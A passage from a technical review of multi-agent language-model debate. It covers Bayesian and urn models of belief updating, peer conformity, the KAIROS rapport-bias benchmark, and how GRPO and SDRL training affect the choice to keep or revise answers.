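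In the two-option example, an agent whose first answer is correct starts with log-odds of log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. Each independent peer with the wrong answer adds −0.41. Two of them bring the total to −0.41, a 40% chance that the agent's answer is correct, so the agent makes a harmful revision. Two identical peers add −0.41 only once, so the total is zero. If the agent also judges the arguments and correctly finds its own more convincing, that adds log(0.75/0.25) = +1.10. The total against two independent peers is then +0.69, and the agent keeps its answer.

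The equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, written with logarithms. It holds whenever the messages had some chance of occurring, so it doesn't predict much, and it does not fix the size of the evidence term. A language model's implicit estimate of its peers' reliability may be far from the truth, and Qiao and colleagues count both misleading messages and good messages that the agent uses badly as negative evidence. An individual-correctness reward can help with both by teaching the agent how much weight to give each kind of message.

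Qiao and colleagues analyse copies of one model by assuming that once an agent has read one message from a copy of itself, a second adds at most a small amount of information. They then prove that replacing the second message with one from a different model adds more information, provided that the different model has enough to add. The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. The information in the theorem is also about the agent's own belief (its current view of possible solutions), not about the correct answer. A new message can be informative in that sense and still mislead, so the paper presents the result as a statement about potential.

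Their experiments with untrained agents fit the idea. When two copies of Qwen2.5-3B discussed problems from five mathematics sets, one agent's average accuracy rose from 36.9% on its first answers to 39.8% by the fifth turn. When Qwen2.5-3B discussed them with Qwen3-4B instead, its accuracy rose from 38.8% to 54.8%. This does not show that difference alone helps, because Qwen3-4B was also better at mathematics, and a more accurate peer provides stronger evidence whether or not it thinks differently.

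### Why discussion may leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reach a more pessimistic result. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent draws its answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the counts. After each turn, it adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own. This is called a Dirichlet-compound-multinomial model.

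Suppose three agents each start with three counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After all three answer, each agent adds the three answers to its counts. On average, 1.8 of them are correct, so the expected belief in the correct answer stays at (3 + 1.8)/(5 + 3) = 60%. The actual belief rises to 75% if all three answers are correct and falls to 37.5% if all three are wrong. This belief is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

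The theorem holds only if an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. If they are instead arranged in a line and read only their neighbours, they can fail to meet it after one turn because they have seen different answers.

This result is consistent with the first example, where following two peers raised accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, because the follower there adopts the majority answer, while an agent in the urn model only shifts its probabilities and draws again. A majority vote on the three first answers would also be right 64.8% of the time, so the follower gains exactly as much as it would from a vote without discussion. Choi and colleagues similarly attribute most of the benefit of discussions in general to the vote.

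Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents on seven question sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% and a vote on first answers averaged 76.9%. A vote after two rounds of discussion averaged 73.8%, and after five rounds about 71%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vote without discussion also did better, at 72.4% against 69.3% after two rounds. They also report that the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

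However, a flat average is weak evidence for the model, because any mechanism in which useful and harmful revisions cancel out would produce one. The average is also not always flat. Among the GPT-4o agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, it rose by more than reconsidering alone could explain.

Pairing a strong agent with a weak one is a sharper test of whether agents do more than count answers, because counting alone would pull both towards the middle. In Qiao and colleagues' untrained pair, the weaker model went from 82.8% to 87.3% on grade-school problems, while the stronger one stayed level (90.4% and 90.5%), so the two were not simply counting each other's answers. The stronger model may have recognised bad arguments, or it may just have been less likely to change its answers.

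Choi and colleagues also tried changing the discussion to favour correct answers. In one version, a program with access to the answer key locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, so peers could still persuade an agent to drop a wrong answer but not a correct one. After five rounds, the average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B was about 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary discussion.

That figure overstates what better judgement could achieve, because the program also locks in lucky guesses. On one set of two-option questions, single agents were right 47.7% of the time, slightly below chance, yet locking raised the score after five rounds from 50.7% to 59.7%. Two versions that used the previous round's majority instead of the answer key averaged 75.2% and 75.8%. Both did better than ordinary discussion but worse than a plain vote on first answers.

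### What reading the arguments adds

In the urn model, an agent counts answers and ignores the reasons given for them. Liu and colleagues add a second source of belief, which they call *private critique*. After reading the discussion, the agent adds a fixed number of extra counts, m, divided among the answers according to its own assessment of the arguments. The critique has an advantage if it puts more counts on the correct answer than the agent's current belief would. If p is the current belief in the correct answer, the advantage is

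$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{critique counts on the correct answer}] - m\,p$$

Their main theorem then gives the expected belief after the next turn:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = p + \frac{\delta}{S + m + wn}$$

Here S is the number of counts the agent already holds, n is the number of answers it reads, and w is the weight it gives each one. With δ = 0, the update is the martingale again. A positive δ raises the expected belief in the correct answer, and a negative one lowers it.

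The earlier agent has three counts for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 60%. It reads three answers at a weight of one each, and its critique adds four counts, three of them (75%) for the correct answer. A critique that matched its existing belief would have added 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 counts for the correct answer, so δ = 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The agent's expected belief rises by 0.6/(5 + 4 + 3) = 0.05, from 60% to 65%.

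Later turns contribute less because each new set of counts is added to a larger existing set. Liu and colleagues show that if δ stays the same, the total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns. The first row of the table shows this for the example, while in the second row the critique stays 75% reliable instead.

| Belief in the correct answer after turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
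| Advantage stays at 0.6 | 65.0% | 68.2% | 70.5% | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Critique stays 75% reliable | 65.0% | 67.1% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 69.7% |

The advantage stays constant only if the critique improves as fast as the belief does, which would require the critique to put 87% of its counts on the correct answer by the fifth turn. This cannot continue forever, because a logarithm grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the agent does not get better at judging arguments during the discussion, its belief approaches 75% but stays below it, so logarithmic growth is an optimistic forecast.

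The assumption that counts accumulate is also doubtful. In the discussions that Choi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ran, each agent's prompt contained its own and its peers' latest responses but no earlier ones, so an agent need not be harder to sway in the fifth turn than in the first. The model also counts a repeated answer as additional evidence every time, even if the peer has learned nothing new or has copied another agent.

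Liu and colleagues keep the condition that the agent's belief matches the average of those it reads. When the two differ, an extra term pulls the agent towards that average. A weak agent could gain from strong peers this way without judging anything. They also assume that the critique adds the same number of counts each turn, but this matters less because their analysis can be extended to a varying number.

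Liu and colleagues' proposition "Training increases critique advantage" assumes that training has made δ positive and concludes that belief then rises. Neither it nor the theorem establishes that training produces a useful critique. That is a question for experiments, and δ is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues approximate it by having another language model grade written critiques, and by subtracting the rate of harmful revisions from the rate of useful ones. That difference is not the theorem's δ, because it also includes the effects of counting peers' answers and of reconsidering alone.

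*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) breaks the martingale in another way, by giving more weight to answers that agents hold with more confidence. Expected belief in the correct answer then drifts upwards, provided that agents' stated confidence tracks their accuracy. The same paper finds that making the first answers more diverse raises the starting chance of success but adds no expected drift in later rounds.

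### When agents become too similar

Discussion can raise each agent's accuracy and still weaken the vote. A vote works because one agent's errors can be outvoted by others that did not make them, and agents that have read the same messages are more likely to make the same errors. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective number of agents. If N agents vote and ρ measures how strongly their answers are correlated, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones, then

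$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Five independent agents count as five, but with a correlation of 0.5 between them they count as 1.7, and with a correlation of 1 they count as one. Adding agents doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, even 100 agents count as fewer than five.

Liu and colleagues use this number to set an upper limit on how often the vote is wrong. The limit assumes that all agents have the same chances of giving each answer and that the correct answer is the most likely. When a wrong answer is the most likely, independent voting makes the group more reliably wrong, so correlation does less harm. The limit supports the direction of the effect but not its size, and it is too loose to predict much in small groups. With five independent agents and two options, it falls below 100%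 only when each agent is right more than about 82% of the time.

There is better evidence that agents' answers become more similar. Qiao and colleagues sampled repeated answers from pairs of agents over five turns and found that the difference between their answers generally shrank, whether or not the agents were moving toward the correct answer.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, groups became much less accurate as they discussed arithmetic questions. Single Qwen2.5-7B agents were right 81.4% of the time, and a vote on five first answers was right 99% of the time. The vote's accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of discussion and 67% after three. Growing similarity among the agents' answers could explain a fall to roughly the accuracy of a single agent, but the further drop suggests that agents were also abandoning correct answers.

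Rewarding an agent only for its own correct answers gives it no reason to prevent this loss. In the two-option example, an agent that follows two independent peers raises its own accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. If all three agents use this rule, each earns more reward, but they all end with the majority's answer, so a second vote is right 64.8% of the time, the same as the vote before the discussion.

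## Does a reward for correct answers make models hold out against wrong peers?

The easiest way to try a reward for individual correctness is to describe it in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) promised agents a reward for each correct answer, but the agents still gave up correct answers. Training with a reward for correctness has worked better, mainly when the training prompts included peers.

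### A promise of payment in the prompt

Wynn and colleagues tested all ten possible groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The groups answered 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, from MMLU, and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each agent answered alone, then twice more after reading its peers' reasoning. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

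With an ordinary prompt, discussion often made groups less accurate. A vote after discussion was less accurate than a vote on the first answers in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The largest fall, from 40% to 28% on MMLU, was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Agents were most likely to drop a correct answer when neither peer shared it.

Wynn and colleagues suspected sycophancy towards other agents and borrowed a remedy from political science, where paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias in their answers to factual questions. Their new prompt put the individual-correctness reward into words. It told each agent that it would receive a fixed payoff if its answer was correct and nothing otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise its total payoff.

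Harmful revisions did not fall significantly, regardless of how many peers shared the agent's answer, and in many cases they rose. Wynn and colleagues plot the results for the two prompts but don't list the rates, so the size of the increase is unclear. The new prompt also left out the old prompt's invitation to use peers' reasoning as "additional advice". That omission probably doesn't explain the result, because if anything it should have made the agents less deferential.

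The experiment is weak evidence about training, though. A survey respondent who expects money may already know the right answer and just stop giving the partisan one, whereas an agent that drops a correct answer after reading two peers may really have concluded that they are right. Telling the agent to be correct doesn't help it find its mistake, and the ordinary prompt had already asked for answers as accurate as possible. If the agent thinks its peers are more reliable than it is, the promised payoff gives it a reason to follow them. Useful revisions might then become more common along with harmful ones, but Wynn and colleagues discuss only the harmful ones.

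Training can work even if the agent has no information about the reward. Over thousands of scored questions, it can learn cues that indicate when its peers tend to be right, which an instruction does not provide.

### How KAIROS builds its peers

Song, Pala and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward for correct answers and tested them against scripted peers. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, is the published version of the one that introduced resistance and utility. Its benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz in which the model sees other players' answers before giving its own. KAIROS contains 3,000 multiple-choice questions from nine existing datasets, covering reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity.

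KAIROS builds different peers for each model. A program first samples the model's answers to a question without any peers. The most frequent answer shows which option the model favours, and how often the model repeats it shows how sure it is. The program uses this information to choose the peers' answers. In the *support* condition, the peers give the model's own answer, and in *oppose-easy* and *oppose-hard* they give a different one.

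The prompt has three to six peers and also shows how they answered earlier questions. The program varies how often they agreed with the model on those questions, from never to always. Song and colleagues call this history of agreement rapport. It made a large difference to Qwen2.5-14B before any training:

| Peers on the current question | Resistance, no past agreement | Resistance, full past agreement |
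|---|---|---|
| Support | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Oppose-easy | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Oppose-hard | 67.5% | 54.0% |

The model gave up many more correct answers when peers who had always agreed with it before now disagreed. Their past agreement is evidence of the peers' reliability only if the model answered the earlier questions correctly.

Utility differed even more between the two kinds of opposition. Qwen2.5-14B repaired about 70% of its wrong answers in the easy condition and 13.9% in the hard one. The most likely reason is that, when the model is wrong, easy opponents give the correct answer and hard opponents give another wrong one. If so, an average over all three conditions understates how readily the model accepts a correct answer from a peer, because on many questions no peer offered one.

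KAIROS also measures revision indirectly. The test prompt doesn't include the model's own first answer to the current question, so a "revision" is a difference between two separate runs, one with peers and one without. Some answers will differ by chance. The example test command in declare-lab's released code, *KAIROS*, samples answers at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in them. The comparison doesn't include a second run without peers to measure how often answers change by chance.

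### What training changed

Song and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 10,000 training examples and the test questions came from different question sets. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to reproduce the correct answer after seeing the question and the peers' answers. With GRPO, it wrote eight responses to each prompt, and any peers' answers in the prompt were fixed text.

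The GRPO versions differed in whether the training prompts contained peers, and they used two kinds of reward. The *outcome reward* depends on getting the answer right. The *debate-style reward* also gives points for an internal debate, in which the model writes lines for several voices, such as a curious one and a sceptical one. A program looks for the labels of these voices, estimates how many are distinct, and gives extra credit when an earlier voice returns. The debate takes place within one model's response, before it answers, and is not an exchange with peers.

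The table gives averages over the five models and nine question sets, worked out from the results for each.

| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 51.2% | 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2% | 44.3% | 8.9 |
| GRPO, debate-style reward, no peers in training | 61.9% | 53.4% | 8.5 |
| GRPO, debate-style reward, peers in training | 61.7% | 57.0% | 4.7 |
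| GRPO, outcome reward, no peers in training | 67.0% | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| GRPO, outcome reward, peers in training | 65.6% | 60.7% | 4.9 |

Training with the plain outcome reward gave the best results with peers present. When the training prompts contained peers, the debate-style version was about four points less accurate, both alone and with peers. That version also had a different system prompt, so the reward for inner voices may not be the only cause. Still, there is no sign that rewarding a model for arguing with itself makes it better at dealing with other agents.

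Supervised fine-tuning made the models easier to sway. Resistance fell by 16.3 points on average, and utility rose by 6.6. The resistance average includes questions where the peers supported the model, so it had little reason to change its answer. If the three conditions were equally common and resistance did not fall when peers supported the model, it must have fallen by about 24 points when they opposed it.

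The fine-tuned models seem to have learned to copy their peers' answers. In the easy condition, Llama-3.2-3B's utility rose from 44.1% to 94.5%, and when peers supported Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, its resistance rose from 81% to 100%. Under hard opposition, where copying is usually a mistake, fine-tuned models could do worse than models that weren't fine-tuned. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the correct answer, and the peers' answers are an easy clue, so the model can learn to rely on them instead of solving the problem.

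GRPO with peers avoided most of this damage. It brought resistance back to within a percentage point of the untrained models while still improving utility. It also helped somewhat under hard opposition, the hardest condition, where Qwen2.5-14B's resistance rose from 54.0% to 57.7% and its utility from 13.9% to 16.7%. So the reward for correct answers did not make the models hold out much more often. They became more accurate among peers mainly because they knew more answers to begin with and corrected more of their wrong ones.

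Some of that improvement may come from writing out reasoning, regardless of the reward. The standard test prompt requests only an answer, while the system prompt for the outcome reward includes an instruction to think first. On competition mathematics, untrained Qwen2.5-14B scored 40.2% alone. A prompt encouraging the model to be confident and independent raised this to 75.1% without training, close to the 78.1% it reached after GRPO with the outcome reward and peers. Such a large gain from a change of persona suggests that, under the standard prompt, the untrained model was answering without working through the problems.

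Peers may also lower accuracy by leading the model to reason less. With the same confidence prompt, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.4% on the mathematics problems alone but only 34.2% with peers, about the same as with peers under the standard prompt (36.6%). It may have followed wrong peers, or it may have imitated the short answers in the transcript instead of working through the problem. Imitating their length would lower its accuracy even if it gave no weight to the peers' views. Training with such transcripts could teach a model to keep reasoning when it sees short answers from peers.

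The fairest comparison in the table is between the two outcome-reward versions, because they share a reward and a system prompt. The version trained without peers was slightly more accurate alone (67.0% against 65.6%) but clearly less accurate with peers (56.6% against 60.7%). Rewarding correctness improved the models' answers in both cases, but they got better at answering with peers mostly when they had trained with peers.

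### Why robustness seems both to fall and to hold

Song and colleagues conclude in their abstract that carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and performance in smaller models. But declare-lab describes the best GRPO version as less robust to social influence than the untrained models. Both statements come from the same project, and the 65.6% and 60.7% figures are the same in the 2025 paper and the presentation of the published version.

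Much of the conflict comes from how the project defines robustness, which is the relative change in accuracy between answering alone and answering with peers. By the averages above, untrained models lost 6.9% of their accuracy when peers were present, and models trained with peers and the outcome reward lost 7.5%. Robustness therefore fell slightly on this measure, even though resistance was almost the same and utility was higher.

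The relative drop also depends on solo accuracy, so it can grow even if resistance and utility stay the same. The table shows what accuracy with peers would be after training if resistance had stayed at 70% and utility at 28%, rates that fit the untrained models' average results.

| Training | Accuracy alone | Expected with peers, rates unchanged | Actual with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
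| Outcome reward, no peers | 67.0% | 56.1% | 56.6% |
| Outcome reward, peers | 65.6% | 55.6% | 60.7% |

By this calculation, training without peers did not make the models noticeably more open to bad influence. Its 10-point drop is close to what the rise in solo accuracy alone would produce. Training with peers improved the models' response to peers by about five points of accuracy. The improvement stays between four and six points for plausible starting values of resistance from 65% to 75%, with utility adjusted to match. The calculation leaves out differences in question difficulty, so it can't show how resistance and utility each changed.

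The same problem affects comparisons between model sizes. Average resistance was 67.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and 74.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, which makes the larger model look more robust. But in a comparison that pooled untrained, fine-tuned and GRPO models, the relative drop was 6.3% for the 3B models and 12.2% for the 14B model, which makes the 14B model look less robust.

Size also enters into the claims about training. Song and colleagues reported that GRPO with peers lowered robustness by about 4% in the 3-billion-parameter models and raised it by about 4% in the larger ones. For the outcome reward, the results for individual models are less tidy:

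| Model | Drop before training, in points | Drop after training with peers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.8 (a gain) | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The drop in accuracy with peers shrank in the two larger Qwen models but grew in Llama-3.1-8B. With 3,000 questions per model, chance alone could shift these differences by a point or two, so only the change for Qwen2.5-3B stands out. A summary of the 2025 results can make Llama-3.1-8B look like a success, apparently because of an error. It lists the untrained model's accuracy alone on reasoning questions as 53.5%, but the model's scores on the three reasoning sets average 40.0%. Using the higher figure makes the untrained model's drop with peers about fifteen points instead of about two, so the trained model looks more robust by comparison.

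The published version also uses "smaller" more broadly, for models of up to 32 billion parameters, which includes all five that Song and colleagues trained. The confidence prompt nearly doubled the relative drop in these smaller models, from 5.7% to 11.3%, but removed a 3.6% drop in larger ones. So a prompt that fails on the models in most training studies may still work on bigger ones. Song and colleagues tested the larger models only with prompts, so their results can't show whether training would help those models.

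### Training only on difficult questions

It would seem efficient to train a model only on the questions it finds difficult, since it has little to learn from the rest. Song and colleagues tried two such filters. One kept questions on which the model had low confidence, and the other kept questions that it had initially answered wrongly. Here are the averages for the three Qwen models with the outcome reward and peers in the training prompts:

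| Training questions | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.8% | 53.2% |
| All questions | 69.5% | 65.0% |
| Low confidence only | 68.8% | 56.5% |
| Initially wrong only | 68.2% | 50.8% |

The filters hardly affected how well the models did alone, but they lowered accuracy with peers by 8 and 14 points. After training only on initially wrong questions, the Qwen models were less accurate with peers than they had been before training. The effect was milder for Llama-3.1-8B. On the six question sets outside reasoning, the filter for initially wrong answers lowered its accuracy with peers by about three points compared with unfiltered training.

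Song and colleagues suggest that filtering may remove the variety a model needs to generalise. The reward itself provides a more specific explanation. If the model first got every training question wrong, keeping its first answer never earns a reward, even when its peers agree with it. Any peer with the right answer disagrees with the model. The model can therefore earn more reward by distrusting its first answer and switching to its peers' answer when they disagree.

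In the test, most of the trained model's first answers are correct, so the same habit produces harmful revisions. The low-confidence filter would instill a weaker form of the habit, because unsure answers are often but not always wrong, and its results do fall in between. The filters are a practical example of a reward that trains an agent to conform because, during training, its peers were unusually helpful or its own answers unusually bad. Direct evidence would require resistance and utility rates for the filtered models, which the published analysis doesn't report separately.

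A shortage of successful responses is another possible cause, but it doesn't easily fit the results. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) reports that, when a model starts from misleading context, training with a reward for the final answer alone often encounters batches with no successes. GRPO then has nothing to reinforce. Questions that the model first answered wrong, shown with wrong peer answers, should produce many such batches. Yet the models learned a good deal from filtered training, and their accuracy when answering without peers rose by more than 11 points. A lack of signal also can't easily explain why they did worse with peers than before.

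The same paper replaces the fixed filter with an opponent that adapts to the model. One role learns to corrupt the context, and the other learns to reach the correct answer anyway. Each receives a verifiable reward at the end. As the second role gets harder to fool, the first has to find more effective errors, so training still includes difficult examples, but they change with the model.

### Answers without reasons

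In KAIROS, the peers choose an option without explaining why. A model can compare their choice with its own, count how many agree, and look at how often they agreed with it before, but it has no argument to check. High resistance and utility scores therefore can't show that the model would reject a bad argument or recognise a good one, respectively. If Agent C from the treasure-chest example took this test, it would see that Agent A had answered 595 but not how Agent A had worked out the number of emeralds.

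What the models learned may also depend on how the program builds the peers. Song and colleagues processed the training and test questions the same way, so the models trained with the same kind of peers they later met in the test. Part of the five-point improvement could come from learning when this kind of peer tends to be right. A test with peers that make their own mistakes would show whether the improvement carries over.

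Arguments can make wrong peers more harmful. Ko, Shin and colleagues, in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent that reads several peers' views and makes the group's final decision. Its accuracy fell as adversarial peers became more numerous, as peers became more capable, and as their arguments became longer. Wynn and colleagues' agents also read real arguments, but they had not been trained with the reward they were promised. The KAIROS models that were trained with such a reward saw only their peers' answers.

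## Does training on disagreements improve the choice between keeping and changing an answer?

Models in KAIROS see only bare answers, but a model that reads two complete solutions with different answers can look for the mistake in one of them. Liu and colleagues train models on such pairs in their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). Agents trained with SDRL made fewer harmful revisions and more useful ones than agents trained with the same kind of reward on solo problems only. The trained models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all the training questions are mathematical.

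### How SDRL sets up a disagreement

Each training step has five parts:

1. The model answers each question eight times on its own, and the program uses DAPO's filter to collect 256 questions with both right and wrong answers.
2. The program picks 128 of these questions at random and takes two of the eight solutions to each.
3. It writes a new prompt that contains the question, one solution in the place of the model's own earlier reply, and the other solution under the label of another agent.
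4. The model writes eight new responses to this prompt (four in the case of the smallest model).
5. The update uses the responses from both stages, each scored on its own final answer.

If the treasure-chest problem were a training question, the prompt might show 595 as the model's own answer and 385 as the other agent's, or the reverse. The prompt tells the model to list where the two solutions conflict and explain the errors step by step. The model should then switch if the other agent is right and defend its own answer if not.

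Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the pair. Random pairing takes any two of the eight solutions, so they may agree. If four are correct, 57% of random pairs contain one correct and one wrong solution, 21% contain two correct and 21% two wrong. Frequency pairing takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, so the two always disagree. Sometimes neither is correct, and the model then earns the reward only if it finds a correct third answer.

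With frequency pairing, the program also shuffles the order. The most common answer is more likely to be correct, so if it always came first, the model could earn most of the reward by keeping "its own" answer without reading anything. After shuffling, when one of the two solutions is right, it is the model's own half the time. Always keeping and always switching then each succeed in half of these cases, so the reward favours neither. Song and colleagues' filtered training questions lacked this balance. To do better than half, the model has to either judge the two solutions or ignore both and solve the question again, and the reward doesn't depend on which it does.

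*ReCrit* (2026), which trains models with opposing, neutral and supportive critics, objects that a reward for the final answer gives the same zero to a model that never solved the question and to one that gave up a correct answer under criticism. SDRL largely avoids this problem because it compares a second-turn response only with others that follow the same pair. If the model's supposed first answer is correct, every wrong response in the group gives up a correct answer, so an extra penalty for doing so wouldn't change the advantages. The objection is stronger when a group mixes responses that follow different first answers.

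Most of the learning from disagreements happens early in training. As the model improves, it picks the correct answer from a pair more reliably, and groups in which all eight responses are correct have zero advantage. The share of these uniform groups would be about 6% at a success rate of 70% and about 66% at 95%. The program replaces uniform groups in the first stage but not in the second, so later steps consist increasingly of ordinary solo training. This keeps the extra computation for SDRL modest, but also means the model practises on disagreements it finds difficult for only part of the run.

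### How much of the gain comes from discussion

The comparison model was trained with *DAPO* on the same questions and with the same correctness reward, but was not given a second solution. Both models were trained with DAPO's other changes to GRPO. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), these include a looser limit on how much training can raise the probability of unlikely tokens, which encourages exploration, and a penalty for overlong responses.

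In the main test, five copies of a model answered questions from four sets of mathematics problems, read all of one another's solutions and answered again. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after that exchange, averaged over the four sets and five runs.

| Model | Training | Vote on first answers | Vote after discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
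| | SDRL, random pairs | 33.6% | 35.8% | +2.2 |
| | SDRL, frequency pairs | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| | SDRL, random pairs | 53.7% | 55.6% | +1.9 |
| | SDRL, frequency pairs | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| | SDRL, random pairs | 56.4% | 60.0% | +3.6 |
| | SDRL, frequency pairs | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

With frequency pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model finished 8 points ahead of its DAPO counterpart. It led by 2.5 points on first answers, and discussion added the other 5.5 by raising the SDRL agents' score 4.9 points and lowering the DAPO agents' score 0.6. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 1.4 points of the 4.8-point lead came from first answers and 3.4 from discussion. For the smallest model, first answers accounted for more than half of a 2.2-point lead.

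The averages make the lead look larger than it is on a typical question. They count the four sets equally, although MATH500 has 500 questions and the other three sets, from the AMC and AIME competitions, have 100 in total. If each question counts equally, the 8-billion-parameter model's lead shrinks from 8 points to about 4.

SDRL models also receive more updates than DAPO models, because they learn from the second-turn responses as well. Liu and colleagues checked whether this explains the result by stopping the 4-billion-parameter model after 125 steps instead of 200, so it used less computation than the baseline. Its vote on first answers was slightly worse than the baseline's (51.8% against 52.8%), but its vote after discussion was better (55.8% against 52.9%). Because the SDRL agents had the lower score before discussion, this is the paper's best evidence that SDRL improves something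 specific to discussion.

Even improved discussion may not be the best use of computing time. When Liu and colleagues sampled 32 solo answers per question (four on MATH500) from the 8-billion-parameter SDRL model and took a vote, it averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% after discussion. For the DAPO version, the vote averaged 58.0% and discussion 53.6%. Five agents answering twice produce only ten responses, so a vote on ten solo answers would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one. The solo tests also used different prompts and answer checking.

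### Which answers the agents changed

Voting after discussion could improve because agents make fewer harmful revisions, more useful ones, or both. Liu and colleagues counted both kinds for the 4-billion-parameter model trained with frequency pairs. Averaged across the four sets, harmful revisions fell from 3.3% to 2.2% and useful ones rose from 5.3% to 9.4%. The figures given for useful revision in the paper's text, a rise from 2.0 to 7.2, are useful revisions minus harmful ones.

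These percentages seem to be shares of all the answers that the agents gave in a single run, not rates of giving up correct answers or repairing wrong ones. On AIME24, five agents give 150 answers to 30 questions, and about 40 of those answers are correct at first. Losing one of the 40 would be a rate of 2.5%, but the paper reports harmful revisions at 0.7%, which is one answer in 150. The AMC23 figures fit the same pattern, since all of them are multiples of one answer in 200.

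Resistance and utility are these figures divided by the shares of answers that were right and wrong at the start. The last two columns of the table give approximate values, with those shares based on each model's accuracy in the solo tests.

| Set | Harmful revisions, DAPO → SDRL | Useful revisions, DAPO → SDRL | Resistance, DAPO → SDRL | Utility, DAPO → SDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 7.5% → 4.9% | 5.8% → 6.1% | 91% → 94% | 34% → 34% |
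| AMC23 | 3.5% → 1.5% | 8.5% → 14.5% | 95% → 98% | 30% → 56% |
| AIME24 | 1.3% → 0.7% | 4.7% → 10.7% | 95% → 97% | 6% → 15% |
| AIME25 | 0.7% → 1.5% | 2.0% → 6.2% | 97% → 94% | 3% → 8% |

Utility rose on three sets and held steady on the fourth, whereas it would have fallen if the agents had become stubborn. Resistance rose on every set except AIME25, where harmful revisions more than doubled. But they rose only from about one answer in 150 to about two in 150, which could easily be chance. The DAPO agents already kept more than nine in ten of their correct answers, so most of the improvement had to come from correcting wrong ones.

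Some of the improvement may reflect better peers, because SDRL seems to have changed how often a wrong agent had a correct peer. On AIME25, a vote over 32 solo answers was 10.6 points more accurate than a single answer for the SDRL model, but only 2.9 points for the DAPO model. On AMC23, the gains from voting were similar for the two models (8.8 and 9.5 points), yet useful revisions rose from 17 answers to 29. The AMC23 result is therefore stronger evidence that the agents themselves became better at using a correct solution.

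Liu and colleagues don't report a test with matched first answers and peer messages, or a second attempt without peers, so the two explanations can't be fully separated. The DAPO model's training also never included prompts that contained earlier solutions, so part of the difference may come from the SDRL agents' training on such long prompts.

### Did the critiques improve?

Private critique is the agent's own assessment of the arguments. To measure it, Liu and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter models to identify the main conflict in a discussion, criticise the competing reasoning, decide whether to revise, and write a new solution. Another language model scored the results.

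| Criterion | Maximum | DAPO | SDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the real disagreement | 2 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Criticism is mathematically correct | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Points to particular steps or errors | 2 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Engages with peers and revises appropriately | 2 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Total | 9 | 3.17 | 3.74 |

SDRL improved all four averages, but the critiques were still poor. The largest gain was in specificity, while correctness stayed below a third of the maximum. The scoring task requires nearly the same steps as the SDRL training prompt, so the SDRL model had been trained on the answer's format as well as its content.

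Good critiques and good choices are also only weakly connected. On AIME24, the correctness of critiques barely rose (from 0.46 to 0.47 out of 3), although useful revisions more than doubled. The agents might have recognised the better solution without being able to explain what was wrong with the other one. Or they might have solved the question again, perhaps using an idea from a peer's solution.

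### Mixed groups and other tasks

A model trained on its own solutions might work well only with copies of itself. Liu and colleagues tested this with groups of five that combined different models or training methods:

| Group | Vote on first answers | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three 4B and two 3B agents, all DAPO | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| Three 4B and two 3B agents, all SDRL | 50.4% | 55.4% |
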